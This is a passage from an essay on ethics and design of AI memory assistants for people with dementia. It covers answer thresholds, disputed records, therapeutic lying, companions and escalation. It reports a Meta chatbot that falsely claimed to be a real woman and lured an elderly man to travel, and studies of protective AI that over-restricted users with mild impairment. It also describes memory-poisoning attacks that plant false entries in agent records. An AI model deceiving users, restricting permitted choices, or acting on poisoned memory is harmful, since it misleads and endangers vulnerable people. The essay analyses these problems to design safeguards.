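This makes her agreement poor evidence that the record is right. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people were worse at identifying who had produced an idea when AI had been involved, and they overestimated how well they had done. Joan might likewise say "yes, I remember that" about something she heard from the assistant at breakfast. Ruth could make the same mistake after reading a summary. Anyone checking the record should ask both of them what they remember before showing it to them.

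### When to answer

An assistant that refused every doubtful question would be safe and almost useless. A simple rule can help its makers decide when it should answer. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *B* the benefit to Joan of a right answer and *C* the cost of a wrong one. On average, answering is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. If refusing is worth nothing, the assistant should answer when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

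*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, an assistant should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The index that Artificial Analysis publishes from the same benchmark weighs right and wrong answers in roughly this way. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals, and a model scores zero if it gives as many correct answers as wrong ones. A company that tuned its assistant to do well on this index would have it answer whenever it was slightly more likely to be right than wrong, which is reasonable for a quiz but not for questions about medicine.

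Suppose Joan asks whether Ruth is coming to lunch. A right answer saves her a phone call, which counts as a benefit of 1. A wrong one wastes some food and disappoints her, which counts as a harm of 2. The assistant should then answer only if its answer is at least 2/(1 + 2), or about 67%, likely to be right. Ruth has come on the last six Thursdays. Adding one imaginary visit and one imaginary absence, a common rule of thumb, gives seven visits in eight, or about 88%. That is high enough for the assistant to answer, preferably by telling Joan that Ruth usually comes on Thursdays.

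Now suppose Joan asks at eleven whether she has taken her pill, and she has not pressed the button. If the assistant wrongly answers "no", she may take a second dose. If a wrong "no" is 200 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold for answering "no" is 200/201, or about 99.5%. If earlier checks of the pillbox show that Joan had missed her pill on nine out of ten mornings without a button press, the assistant is 90% likely to be right. It still shouldn't answer "no", because the average result would be a net harm about 19 times as large as the benefit of a right answer.

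The threshold is different if she did press the button and the assistant is considering "yes", because a mistake would probably lead to a missed dose. If a missed dose is 20 times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold is about 95%. All these ratios are invented, and a pharmacist should help set the real ones, since missing a dose of some medicines may be worse than taking an extra one.

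The rule assumes that refusing does no harm, but Joan might hear "I don't know" and take a pill to be on the safe side. If the harm from refusing is *A*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *A*)/(*B* + *C*). It is usually better to make refusing less harmful than to guess more often. The assistant can tell Joan that it isn't sure, ask her to look in Thursday's compartment of the pillbox, and suggest that she ring the pharmacist if that doesn't help.

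*p* is the hardest number to estimate. A search score is not a probability, and a model's stated confidence is useful only if somebody has tested it, for example by checking whether about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Very high thresholds need a lot of testing. Even if a system answered 600 medication questions without a mistake, its makers could be only about 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.5%. They can't rely on users like Joan to report errors, since she doesn't notice most of them.

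### Whose account to use

When Joan, Ruth and the record disagree, the best source depends on the question. Joan has authority over her own wishes and values. If she says she doesn't enjoy church any more, the assistant shouldn't correct her by citing ten cheerful conversations about it. But she has no special authority on past events, and may sincerely but wrongly insist that the doctor never mentioned her tablets.

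The record is good evidence of what people said near the microphone, especially if the audio still exists, but weak evidence of anything else. The assistant should never tell Joan that something didn't happen just because it has no recording, since the microphone is off for most of her day. Wilson and colleagues imagine someone describing an awkward conversation while an AI agent offers an alternative, "perhaps more factual" account. That could help establish who said what, but if Joan felt that Ruth was short with her, a transcript of polite words doesn't prove her wrong.

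Ruth can fill in what the record missed, such as something the doctor said in the corridor. She can also misremember, or describe events in a way that suits her. Her account deserves more weight when it goes against her interests, for instance if she admits that she forgot to collect the prescription. The surgery and the pharmacy keep their own records of medicine doses, so nobody should have to choose between Joan's, Ruth's and the assistant's accounts.

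### Corrections and tampering

The easiest way to correct the record is to replace the old entry, but if the correction is wrong, nobody can find out what the old entry contained. Jawaid and colleagues rule out replacing entries because they think silently rewriting a record of someone's life is worse than a transcription error. REMORA keeps earlier versions of edited entries but answers from the corrected version, so whoever edited an entry last determines what Joan hears.

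The assistant could give Joan both versions every time. This is more honest when there is a real dispute, but tiresome after a small correction. If she has changed the plumber's name from Pearce to Pierce, she doesn't want to hear both names whenever she asks about him. Giving both versions also helps a relative who lies, because the assistant then gives the lie as much attention as a clear recording.

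A log of every edit would discourage tampering only if somebody reads it and it shows who made each edit. REMORA has a single account, so any edits Ruth made using Joan's password would look like Joan's own.

These policies work better in combination. If the audio settles the matter, the assistant should give the corrected version and keep the original beside it. If it doesn't, the assistant should give both versions and name the source of each until somebody resolves the dispute. The log should record every edit, including the company's, with the editor's name. Deletion needs an exception, because keeping Margaret's secret in the edit history would defeat the purpose of deleting it. The log can record that someone removed an entry on a certain day without keeping its contents.

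Outsiders can also plant false entries. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) added false information to agents' memories, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about computing. The additions changed 82 of 1,064 answers (about 8%). One model changed more than a third of its answers on cybersecurity, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed almost none on any subject. These results are only partly reassuring, because a model's training may help it resist false notes about computing but doesn't cover what Joan's doctor told her.

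TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an attack in which someone plants a false contact in an assistant's memory. A month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, the assistant recommends that contact without any sign of a problem. One published method works through ordinary queries, without access to the stored memory.

A fraudster could add false information to the record without typing anything. He could visit Frank, the widower whose daughter asked about his will, and say within range of the microphone that Frank's bank has a new phone number. The assistant should store this only as something a visitor said. When Frank asks for the bank's number, the assistant should give the number from a list that he and someone he trusts have checked.

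### Did Frank lend his son the money?

In October, Frank asks his assistant whether his son Daniel owes him money. Frank believes he lent Daniel £3,000 for a van. Daniel says the money was a present. Frank's daughter Claire is sure it was a loan, but she expects to inherit half of Frank's estate, so she would gain if Daniel repaid the money.

The record contains a conversation from April in which Frank told Daniel, "I'll let you have the three thousand, and you can sort me out when you're straight." The assistant's summary described this as a loan. In September, someone using Frank's account changed "lent" to "gave".

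Frank's bank statement can show whether he paid the money, which the April conversation can't, because people don't always do what they say they will. Whether it was a loan is harder to establish. Even if the audio confirms that the transcript is accurate, "sort me out" is vague, though it sounds like repayment. The summary adds no evidence because it is only the software's interpretation of the same words. The September edit adds little until somebody knows who made it. Daniel may have made it to try to keep the money, or Frank may have forgiven the debt and corrected the record himself.

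Suppose there is an 80% chance that the April arrangement was a loan. The chance that Daniel still owes the money is lower, because Frank could have forgiven the debt in the garden, where there is no microphone. If wrongly accusing Daniel would be nine times as bad as a right answer would be good, the assistant should answer "yes" only if the chance that he owes the money is above 90%, which it isn't. It shouldn't answer "no" either, because there is even less evidence for that answer and a mistake could cost Frank £3,000.

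The assistant can still tell Frank that he and Daniel discussed £3,000 in April, that the money was first recorded as a loan in the summary, and that someone changed that entry in September. It can offer to play the conversation. It should also report that Daniel calls the money a present and Claire calls it a loan, without treating either account as a correction to what Frank said in April.

What should happen now is a separate question, which Frank should answer if he has the capacity. He may want the money back, or prefer to let Daniel keep it whatever they agreed. Someone who won't inherit should ask him when neither of his children is in the room, then add his dated answer to the record without changing the April entry. When Frank asks again in November, the assistant can read him that note and play the April conversation if he wants to hear it.

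## Answering questions whose true answer causes distress

Five or six times a day, Frank asks when his wife Eileen will be home. His record clearly shows that she died three years ago. Whenever Claire tells him so, he weeps as if hearing it for the first time, and within the hour he asks again. If Claire says Eileen is at the shops, he relaxes, but only because he can't remember that Eileen died.

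### Truth, validation, distraction and lies

Claire has four main options. She can tell Frank the truth. She can respond to the feeling behind his question, perhaps by asking what he misses about Eileen, an approach dementia carers call validation. She can distract him with a walk. Or she can tell him a therapeutic lie, a falsehood meant to spare him distress.

Kant held that even a kind lie does harm, because it weakens the trust on which all agreements depend. Hughes (2021), in *Truthfulness and the person living with dementia*, doesn't go that far but thinks lying to people with dementia has become too easy. In 25 years of practice, Hughes can't recall a case in which carers had to keep up a lie for a long time. He does remember a man whose sons forbade staff to tell him that his wife had died. The man became violent enough to need medication. When a member of staff told him anyway, he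 was very upset, but his agitation faded and he came off the drugs. Another patient, who had lost her husband and son, grieved again each time she was told. Hearing it became easier, and eventually she remembered both deaths without being prompted.

These are one doctor's recollections, so they can't show how often the truth helps. But they are a good reason not to conclude from a few terrible afternoons that Frank will never take in the news.

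Carter (2021), in *Grief, trauma and mistaken identity*, defends deceiving someone who keeps asking despite repeated correction. In people with dementia, the feeling a conversation causes often outlasts the memory of what was said, so hearing that Eileen is dead could leave Frank miserable all afternoon without knowing why. Carter argues that insisting on the truth disrespects him by treating him as if he had a memory he lacks. Carers should first avoid contradicting him while they look for the need behind the question. If that fails, they should try distracting him, and only if that fails too should they speak as if Eileen were alive, staying as close to the truth as they can.

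The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2009 report *Dementia* treats telling the truth as the starting point but accepts evasive or partial answers when the truth causes significant distress. It says a direct lie will only very rarely be the best option. It describes a husband who always told his wife he was "going shopping" when he left her care home, because "goodbye" sounded to her like a long separation. His words were false but told her what she wanted to know, that he would be back soon.

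Kirtley and Williamson (2016), in *What is Truth?*, report on an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity. Its panel of 21 included two people with dementia and two family carers. The panel placed five responses on a line from truth to lies, and the report illustrates them with Nora, a care-home resident who asks for her dead husband, John:

- **Telling the whole truth:** staff take her somewhere quiet, look at photographs with her and talk about his funeral.
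- **Looking for another meaning:** a carer asks how they met, to find out whether she wants John himself or, say, a hug.
- **Distracting:** a carer invites her to see the new tulips.
- **Going along with her:** Nora asks if John is still at work, and the carer says that would make sense at half past two.
- **Lying:** a carer tells her that John is at work, to stop her from attacking a resident she accuses of hiding him.

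The panel would start as near to the truth as possible and move further from it only to avoid unnecessary distress. It considered some distress necessary, since grief is part of life, and advised carers to try the truth again later even if it had gone badly before. Its distinction between the last two responses is less convincing, because both leave Nora believing that John is at work. Whether Nora or the carer mentioned work first may matter more to the carer's conscience than to Nora.

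Practice is much looser. Hughes cites a survey in which 96% of British nurses and care staff said they had lied to people with dementia. For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), a researcher worked as a nurse on two hospital wards and recorded 250 lies by 63 staff in 338 hours, counting anything short of the whole truth as a lie. Staff often lied automatically, just to give some reply or end the conversation. When they showed empathy and wanted to meet the patient's needs, the exchange always went well. But the researcher recorded only untruths, so the study can't show whether an equally kind, truthful answer would also have worked.

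### What people with dementia accept

Day, James and colleagues (2011), in *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, interviewed people with dementia and then interviewed them again to develop the findings. They accepted lies told in the best interests of the person with dementia. Their judgement depended partly on whether the person would be aware of the lie and on the carer's reason for telling it.

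Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Telling a ‘good or white lie’*, held focus groups in Ireland and Northern Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 unpaid carers. Some of those with memory problems at first rejected all lies, then made an exception for news that would cause pain and soon be forgotten. Others suggested changing the subject. One wanted to be told about deaths while still at the current stage of the illness, but several thought a white lie more acceptable for someone less aware. They wanted the decision left to someone who knew the person well. Some also worried that lies would damage their trust in carers and leave them with even less control.

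This is useful evidence against both a total ban on lying and a general licence to lie. But the samples were small, and Casey and colleagues recruited people with memory problems through dementia organisations. People who can discuss the question in a group are mostly imagining a later stage of the disease, and the participants were judging relatives and nurses rather than software.

### What changes when software answers

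Lying troubles Claire. Kirtley and Williamson quote a carer who always went along with her mother's beliefs and felt that her whole life had become untrue. Software has no such discomfort to restrain it. If Frank asked six times a day, an assistant could tell him the same lie 2,190 times a year, and Claire's last resort would become its default. It could also give him a gentle, truthful answer every time, which few daughters could manage. Its ability to keep answering is a good reason to let it respond to Frank, but doesn't justify letting it lie.

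Frank also trusts the assistant as a memory. He asks it about Eileen for the same reason he asks it about his pills, and if it sometimes makes things up for his own good, he can't tell when. Even a mild evasion can do damage. One nurse whom Murray and colleagues observed told a patient looking for his late wife that she didn't know where she was and hadn't seen her. If the assistant said "I don't know" in the same situation, Frank could no longer rely on those words to mean that the record has no answer.

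A lie can also end up in the assistant's records. If the assistant tells Frank that Eileen is at her sister's and he repeats this to a neighbour, the assistant may store it as news about Eileen. Frank may also act on the lie by cooking for two or going out to meet her bus. Claire would probably notice him putting on his coat, but an assistant that only hears him might not.

A lie might also miss what Frank needs. Boddington (2025), in *Dementia care*, describes hospital patients who tried to get out of bed to use the toilet. Staff told them they were wearing pads, then raised the bedrails when they kept trying. The patients looked irrational, but they had an ordinary need. Frank may ask for Eileen because he is hungry or it is getting dark. If the company measures success by how quickly he stops asking, a lie will probably score well even if he is still hungry.

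Validation is easier for software to do honestly, as long as it doesn't claim feelings of its own. It can reasonably say "You sound as if you miss her", but not "I miss her too".

### Imitating a relative's voice

Carter considers whether carers might have to pretend to be a dead husband and calls the idea grotesque. The pretence would probably fail to meet the person's need and could make them distrust their carers. Few carers could have done it convincingly, but software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so an assistant could phone every evening in Eileen's voice to say that she is running late.

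Frank might well be calmer afterwards. But he might also ask why she never comes home, or whether he has upset her, and the software would have to invent a reason. Eileen never agreed to any of this, and their children might find it unbearable to overhear.

A genuine recording is different if the assistant introduces it honestly, for example as Eileen talking at Claire's wedding. Playing her old voicemail saying she will be home by six, without explaining what it is, would deceive him as much as a copy would.

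Imitating Claire to get Frank to take his pills would cause other problems. He would learn to obey a voice that any fraudster could copy, and Claire would have to answer for promises she never made. A real call from her is better, even if she can only manage one a day. For similar reasons, the inquiry panel preferred real shops and trips out over fake bus stops and painted shop fronts in care homes.

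### Permission given in advance

Suppose Frank, early in his illness, wrote an advance instruction: "If I forget that Eileen has died and hearing it keeps hurting me, let me think she's at the shops." The instruction answers the objection that other people are deciding what he can bear. He knew Eileen and himself, and he may care more about peaceful evenings than about accuracy. It might also relieve some of Claire's guilt. Kirtley and Williamson recommend asking people in advance for their views on truth-telling.

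The main objection is that Frank can't withdraw his permission, because while he believes the lie he doesn't know there is anything to object to. Joan, by contrast, could see the light on her microphone and object to it. Frank may also have been wrong to expect that the grief would be fresh every time, since it wasn't for Hughes's patient. It is also unclear whether his instruction to lie covers a question about Eileen's funeral, or about changing his will now that she has died.

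Someone who favours the instruction could reply that Claire and a nurse could check on Frank's behalf by reviewing the log and trying the truth again every few months. The instruction could also list exceptions. *Guidelines on therapeutic lying* (James, Wood-Mitchell and colleagues, 2006) likewise recommends that care homes document when staff should not lie, separately for each resident if necessary.

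These replies justify withholding the news better than they justify lying about it. If the assistant only stops volunteering that Eileen is dead, Frank can still find out by asking. If it may lie, it will have to lie again when he is closest to finding out. A sensible limit is for the instruction to let software stay silent but not make false statements. The people Frank trusts could also be allowed to lie, because they can see how he reacts and can be held responsible for what they say.

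This limit rules out a lie that might comfort him when everything else has failed, and at three in the morning the assistant may be the only one there to help. None of these studies tested whether truthful comfort from software works well enough, so the limit is a cautious judgement that better evidence could change.

### AI companions and the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Frank might enjoy talking to the assistant even when he has no question. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults* summarises "AI Companions for Dementia", a 2025 article by Julian De Freitas, who studies AI and consumer psychology. De Freitas points out that a companion can respond to the same story any number of times without impatience. Brief chats over one week have also reduced loneliness, especially in the most isolated people. That is encouraging,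 but a week is too short to show how a companion would affect Frank over a year.

De Freitas worries that language models, which tend to agree with people, could reinforce delusions. If Frank said Eileen was on her way, an agreeable companion might start discussing what to cook for her. De Freitas also worries that some companions use emotional messages to keep people from logging off, and that families may visit less if they think software is keeping someone company. De Freitas wants trials of the products companies sell, and research with the people who use them. Such trials should measure whether users feel less lonely and count visits and calls from other people.

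The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, shows the harm a companion chatbot's lies can lead to. According to Longreads, he had declined mentally after a stroke in 2017, and Facebook had become his main social outlet. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes his romantic chats on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He set out with a suitcase and fell while hurrying through the dark to catch a train. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) dates the fall to 25 March 2025 and his death to three days later. He was travelling only because of the chatbot's invitation, though he could have fallen on any journey.

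Reuters also obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbots. Particle.news' *Meta Revises AI Chatbot Guidelines Following Fatal Lure of Elderly User*, a summary of the coverage, says the standards allowed chatbots to present themselves as real people. A Meta spokesman said the examples Reuters cited were erroneous and that the company had removed them. But Particle.news' *Meta Drops AI Chatbot Guidelines for Minors Following Fatal Avatar Meetup* reports that Meta removed only the passages about romantic role-play with minors and still allowed such role-play with adults.

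The chat carried a small "AI" label, which evidently wasn't enough. A label is weak protection for someone with cognitive problems, especially when the chatbot contradicts it. Frank's assistant should tell him that it is software whenever he asks, and never invite him to meet it or claim that someone is waiting for him.

### A sequence for Frank

The assistant shouldn't be the first to tell Frank that Eileen has died, because it can't sit with him while he cries. Claire or a nurse should tell him in person, on several days. If he begins to take it in, the assistant can answer him in the same words they used. If he still grieves each time as if he were hearing it for the first time, they can agree that the assistant should normally start at step 2.

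| Step | What the assistant does | What this preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells him gently that Eileen died three years ago | His trust in the record and his chance to grieve | His calm, perhaps several times a day |
| 2 | Says he seems to be missing her and asks how they met | Honest words and his bond with her | A direct answer; he may go on expecting her |
| 3 | Asks if he is hungry, cold or lonely, and offers to ring Claire | The chance to meet the need behind the question | Some of Claire's evening and some of his privacy |
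| 4 | Offers music he likes or a look at the garden | Some relief without a false statement | The subject he raised, at least for now |
| 5 | If he asks outright whether she is dead, says yes and offers to ring someone | His access to the truth when he wants it | Comfort, because he may grieve again |
| 6 | If he is still distressed, contacts a person, who may choose to go along with him | Judgement by someone who can answer for it | Speed, and any help at all if nobody picks up |

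Steps 2 to 4 still withhold the truth, and Murray and colleagues would count some of these replies as lies. But unlike an invented shopping trip, they let Frank reach step 5 whenever he asks. The assistant should log which step he reaches and at what time. If he reaches step 6 around 6 p.m. most evenings, Claire could try having someone eat with him.

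## When to warn, delay or call someone

One evening Frank stops asking when Eileen will be home, puts on his coat and sets off to meet her bus. The assistant could let him go, try to delay him or ring Claire. Frank may get lost in the dark, but he has walked to that bus stop for 40 years. If the assistant rings Claire every time he opens the front door, he soon won't be able to go anywhere without someone coming to fetch him.

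### The case for letting people take risks

Frank stands to lose the dignity of risk. The idea is that treating people as adults includes letting them take reasonable risks. Perske (1972) set it out in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the standard term of the time) after visiting Swedish and Danish services for people with intellectual disabilities. A youth club in Stockholm expected members to find their own way to its rooms in the city centre, and sometimes took them to an unfamiliar district and left them to get home alone. In a workshop in Örebro, 15 deaf young men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. Because they couldn't rely on hearing when a machine was about to break, the foreman taught them to watch for it.

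Perske argued that shielding people from ordinary risks damages their self-respect, holds back their development and lowers them in other people's eyes. He wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". His evidence was what he saw on a tour, and he gave no accident figures. The argument about development applies less well to dementia, because Joan will probably get less safe every year, whereas a club member who learns the route gets safer every week. The other two arguments apply to her fully. The foreman is a good model for a memory assistant because he reduced the danger without taking away the lathe.

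English law protects some of this freedom. An unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity, so Joan may walk on an icy path if she understands that she could fall. The judge in *Local Authority X v MM and Another; re MM (An Adult)* (2007) asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" and said that people who protect vulnerable adults should accept manageable risks for the sake of the person's happiness.

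The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* tells people to consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the purpose as effectively. A torch by the door restricts Joan less than a lock, and it may be enough if the danger is that she will trip, but it won't help if she forgets where she lives.

### The duty to prevent serious harm

Leaving people alone can also fail them. Curnow, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home*, cite research that ranks wandering as the third biggest cause of accidental injury in people with dementia. *Understanding Safeguarding for People Living with Dementia* (2025) describes people with dementia as being at disproportionately high risk of abuse and neglect. If Joan walks out at night because she thinks she is late for a job she left in 1998, she hasn't decided to risk freezing, so respecting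 her autonomy doesn't require letting her go.

The Act therefore lets people restrain someone if they reasonably believe that she lacks capacity, that restraint is in her best interests and that it is necessary to prevent harm to her. The restraint must also be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restricting her movement counts as restraint whether or not she resists, so a smart lock that kept Joan indoors would need this justification even if she never tried the handle. The Act also allows urgent steps to prevent a serious deterioration in a person's condition while a court considers a dispute.

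*Risk assessment for people living with dementia*, a systematic review by Hoe, Profyri and colleagues (2023), found that people with dementia generally tolerate risk, while professionals may avoid it because of their organisations' requirements. Most studies of risk scales ignored whether the person with dementia understood the risk, and no scale had enough evidence to show that it was useful. A company therefore has no proven risk score to build into its assistant.

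In data on 451 people in the ATTILA trial, Curnow and colleagues found that living arrangements and carer support influenced the choice of devices more than risk or cognitive impairment did. Location trackers and movement alerts were most common among people who lived with someone. One likely reason is that someone has to respond to these devices, which also means they may address the carer's worries more than the user's needs.

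### What 45 people's experience of protective AI shows

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, a paper for the accessibility conference ASSETS, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that people with cognitive impairment had already used. The study covered 45 people aged 60 or over, of whom 22 had mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe impairment. The researchers interviewed 31 of them and relied on a relative or doctor to describe the other 14. The systems answered medical questions, managed health routines, trained memory or offered company, and some combined a language model with fixed rules.

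Meng and colleagues identified five ways in which these systems shaped what users could do:

- **AI capability constraint** limits what the system will say. When one man asked whether his dizziness was serious, it told him there could be many causes and that he should contact a doctor.
- **Human oversight embedding** requires another person's involvement. A man who tried to change the time of a reminder found that the system wanted a second person's face recognition first.
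- **Cognitive engagement maintenance** keeps the user thinking. A system asked a man who had mislaid his medicine whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered.
- **Human–AI relationship regulation** limits long chats and encourages users to do something else or talk to other people.
- **Risk transparency and control** covers recording notices, permission settings and warnings. One woman got a message telling her to leave a matter to her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said.

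The third helps people take part in a decision, while the other four mainly protect them by limiting what they or the system can do. Carers and doctors liked the protection, but almost all the people with mild impairment complained about it. The 60-year-old man with the reminder wanted to chat with AI like anyone else and said, "This kind of care makes me suffocate." A woman said separate safeguards added up until tasks she could once do alone took many steps and involved other people.

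The man who asked about his dizziness trusted the system more because it wouldn't diagnose him. But he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." He had the same impairment in both cases, which suggests that a safeguard should depend on the decision as well as on how impaired the person is.

Complaints almost disappeared from the accounts of people with severe impairment. One relative said of a woman in this group, "She just does whatever she's told." A man with moderate impairment said he would once have been quite angry about getting so little information, but that it now suited him. Meng and colleagues caution that the lack of complaints does not prove the safeguards worked well. People with severe impairment used the systems less and expected less of them, and carers often operated them on their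 behalf. Some may also have lost the ability to recognise a restriction or object to it.

The study's method produced part of this pattern. Only proxies spoke for the 11 people with severe impairment, and the researchers removed anything the proxies said about patients' inner feelings. That was careful, but resentment in this group could then hardly appear in the results, however strong it was. Six or seven of the 14 proxies were doctors (the paper gives both figures), who mostly saw the patients in clinics. The researchers also interviewed people at one point in time, so they compared different people instead of following anyone as their impairment progressed.

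The evidence that protection helps people with severe impairment is weaker than the evidence that it frustrates people with mild impairment. The evidence of benefit rests on what carers and doctors valued, because nobody counted the accidents or bad decisions that the safeguards prevented. The people with mild impairment spoke for themselves, but they spoke from memory, and the interview guide included prompts about refusals and requests for confirmation. Joan may pass through all three groups, and if the company judges her safeguards by how often she complains, they will seem to improve as she gets worse.

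### A ladder of responses

*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) sorts an AI system's actions by the authority each one needs. The system may record an event or suggest something without approval. It may take a reversible step, such as giving a reminder, if the care plan already allows it. It needs a named person's approval to share a summary or start a professional review. It may never diagnose, change medication or restrain anyone. Emergency calls follow routes that the care service has set in advance, and the language model can't downgrade them.

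These levels control what the system may do to Joan's care. An assistant also needs guidance on how strongly to urge Joan herself, so the scale below has more steps at the lower end.

| Response | Example | What it may cost Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | She leaves for her usual walk | Nothing, unless the assistant has missed a danger |
| Offer information | "It gets dark at half past four" | A moment's attention |
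| Remind | "You wanted to take your torch" | Irritation, if she hadn't forgotten |
| Warn | "The river path is flooded" | Some peace of mind |
| Ask for a pause | "Could you check the pillbox first?" | Time, and some of her sense of being in charge |
| Contact the person she chose | It rings Margaret | Privacy, and perhaps the outing |
| Call emergency services | It gives them her location | Privacy, and control over who comes |

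These options deliberately leave out locking the door. The legal test for restraint depends on what somebody reasonably believes, so a person should make that decision and answer for it.

The 14 carers and practitioners interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) often noticed when a person with dementia was disoriented but deliberately said nothing. They did so because a correction could cause anger and might be forgotten within minutes. One thought people would take a correction better from a computer than from a carer who corrects them all day. Another said that a robot should know whether someone prefers to be told or asked. Both ideas are worth testing, but the researchers interviewed nobody with dementia.

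Five things should determine how strongly the assistant responds. Severe harm justifies a stronger response than a nuisance. So does harm that nobody can undo, since Joan can't reverse taking a pill the way she can come home from a walk. Probability matters because almost everything people do carries a remote chance of disaster. Joan's present understanding matters too, and the assistant can often learn something about it by asking one ordinary question, such as where she is going. Finally, if she accepted this risk earlier, when she could weigh it up, the assistant should leave her alone for longer. That acceptance counts for less if the danger has grown since.

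The assistant doesn't have to go through the steps in order. If Joan has a bad fall and doesn't answer, it should skip the reminders and get help.

Medda and Gong weight likelihood, potential harm, uncertainty and departure from routine, then add them to get a single risk index. This is convenient but can mislead. With equal weights and scores from 0 to 1, an event that is certain but harmless gets 0.25 from likelihood and harm together, and so does a catastrophe that can't happen. Multiplying likelihood by harm would give zero for both. Counting any departure from routine as risk also means that Joan's first evening at a choir scores higher than another evening in front of the television.

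Medda and Gong's design checks consent and authority first, so that a high score can't authorise a forbidden action. It passed all 18 of their simulated cases, while a simple alarm system passed two. But they based the cases on the same requirements as the design, and no patients took part. The tests therefore show that the software follows its rules, but they don't show whether those rules keep people safe.

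### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one outing in 200 is dangerous, and that a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It raises an alarm on 95% of dangerous outings and stays quiet on 95% of safe ones. That sounds excellent, but over 4,000 outings it produces these results:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 199 | 218 |
| No alarm | 1 | 3,781 | 3,782 |
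| Total | 20 | 3,980 | 4,000 |

Only 19 of the 218 alarms are real, or about 9%. The detector is wrong about only a small share of safe outings, but there are so many safe outings that their false alarms swamp the real ones. In general, if *b* is the share of outings that are dangerous, the share of alarms that are real is:

sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

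The figures are invented, but the detector's accuracy is realistic. *Disorientation detection by mining GPS trajectories for cognitively-impaired elders* (2015) reports a 95% detection rate with under 3% false positives on location data from ten people. If one outing in 200 were dangerous, about 14% of alarms would be real at a 3% false-positive rate. That detector looked for unusual routes as possible signs of disorientation, and many people who take one are in no danger.

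The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. If Joan goes out once a day, she will set off about 18 false alarms a year. She could easily put up with being asked 18 times if she would like directions. But if Ruth drives over and brings her home each time, Joan loses 18 walks a year to prevent fewer than two dangerous ones, and she may start leaving her phone at home.

So many false alarms will also change how Ruth responds. If she starts ignoring half of all alerts, she will respond to only about 48% of the dangerous outings, even though the detector still catches 95%. Seven of the people Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed said that whether a household keeps using a system depends heavily on how much of it the carer can tolerate.

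Asking Joan a question before calling anyone can prevent many needless calls. Suppose her answers rule out nine in ten false alarms, but also wrongly rule out one in ten real ones. Of the 218 alarms, about 20 false and 17 real ones would still lead to a call, so 46% of calls would be about a real danger. But the assistant would miss about three of the 20 dangerous outings instead of one. These figures assume that Joan hears the question and that her answer adds information the detector didn't have.

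The same detector would also suit some people much better than others. For a man who gets into danger on one outing in 20, half of its alarms would be real. His family might reasonably want the assistant to phone someone when the alarm goes off, while Joan's family should settle for having it ask a question.

### A walk, a pill and a bank transfer

At a quarter past four on a November afternoon, Joan puts on her coat for the walk round the park she has taken since she retired. In January she told the psychologist that she would rather risk a fall than give it up, and agreed to let her phone check her location while she was out. The assistant mentions that it will soon be dark and that her torch is on the hook, and after that it should keep quiet.

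An hour later Joan is still out, walking up and down near the ring road. The assistant asks if she would like directions home. If she says she is admiring the Christmas lights, it can leave her alone. If she says she is looking for her mother's house, it should phone Margaret, the person Joan chose for this, and keep talking to Joan. Joan accepted the risk of tripping in the dark, but not of wandering in the frost without knowing where she lives. If nobody answers and she can't get somewhere safe, the assistant should call emergency services.

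Going out in slippers at three in the morning is much more likely to be a mistake, so the assistant should first try to delay the person. One carer suggested to Akinrintoyo and Salomons that a robot could say that it is dark outside and not yet time to get up.

The assistant should pause sooner over the pill than over the walk. *The evaluation of a decision support system integrating assistive technology* (Nap, Stolwijk and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispenser that reminds people to take their medicine, has a button for them to confirm that they have taken it, and reports their responses to carers. Suppose Joan has one and pressed the button at eight, but at eleven she tells the assistant that she is about to take her morning tablet. The assistant can't be sure from the button press that she has already taken it. A missing entry wouldn't show that she hadn't, because, as Medda and Gong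 point out, a device can fail and people sometimes take their medicine elsewhere.

If someone may be about to take a second dose of her medicine, the assistant should ask her to wait while she checks the pillbox. Waiting a few minutes usually does almost no harm, while a second dose could do lasting harm. If she has already swallowed a second tablet, the right response depends on the medicine, so a pharmacist should decide in advance which double doses require a phone call and which require an ambulance.

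Joan might also skip a tablet on purpose because it makes her dizzy. Reminding her every ten minutes until she gives in would overrule her decision. The assistant should instead offer to help her tell the doctor.

Payments are harder to judge because a generous gift can look like fraud. Suppose Frank asks the assistant to help him send £9,000. He might want to give it to the lifeboat charity, or a caller might have told him to move it to a "safe account". The amount is the same and equally unusual for him in either case, so a detector that uses only the amount and his habits can't distinguish the two.

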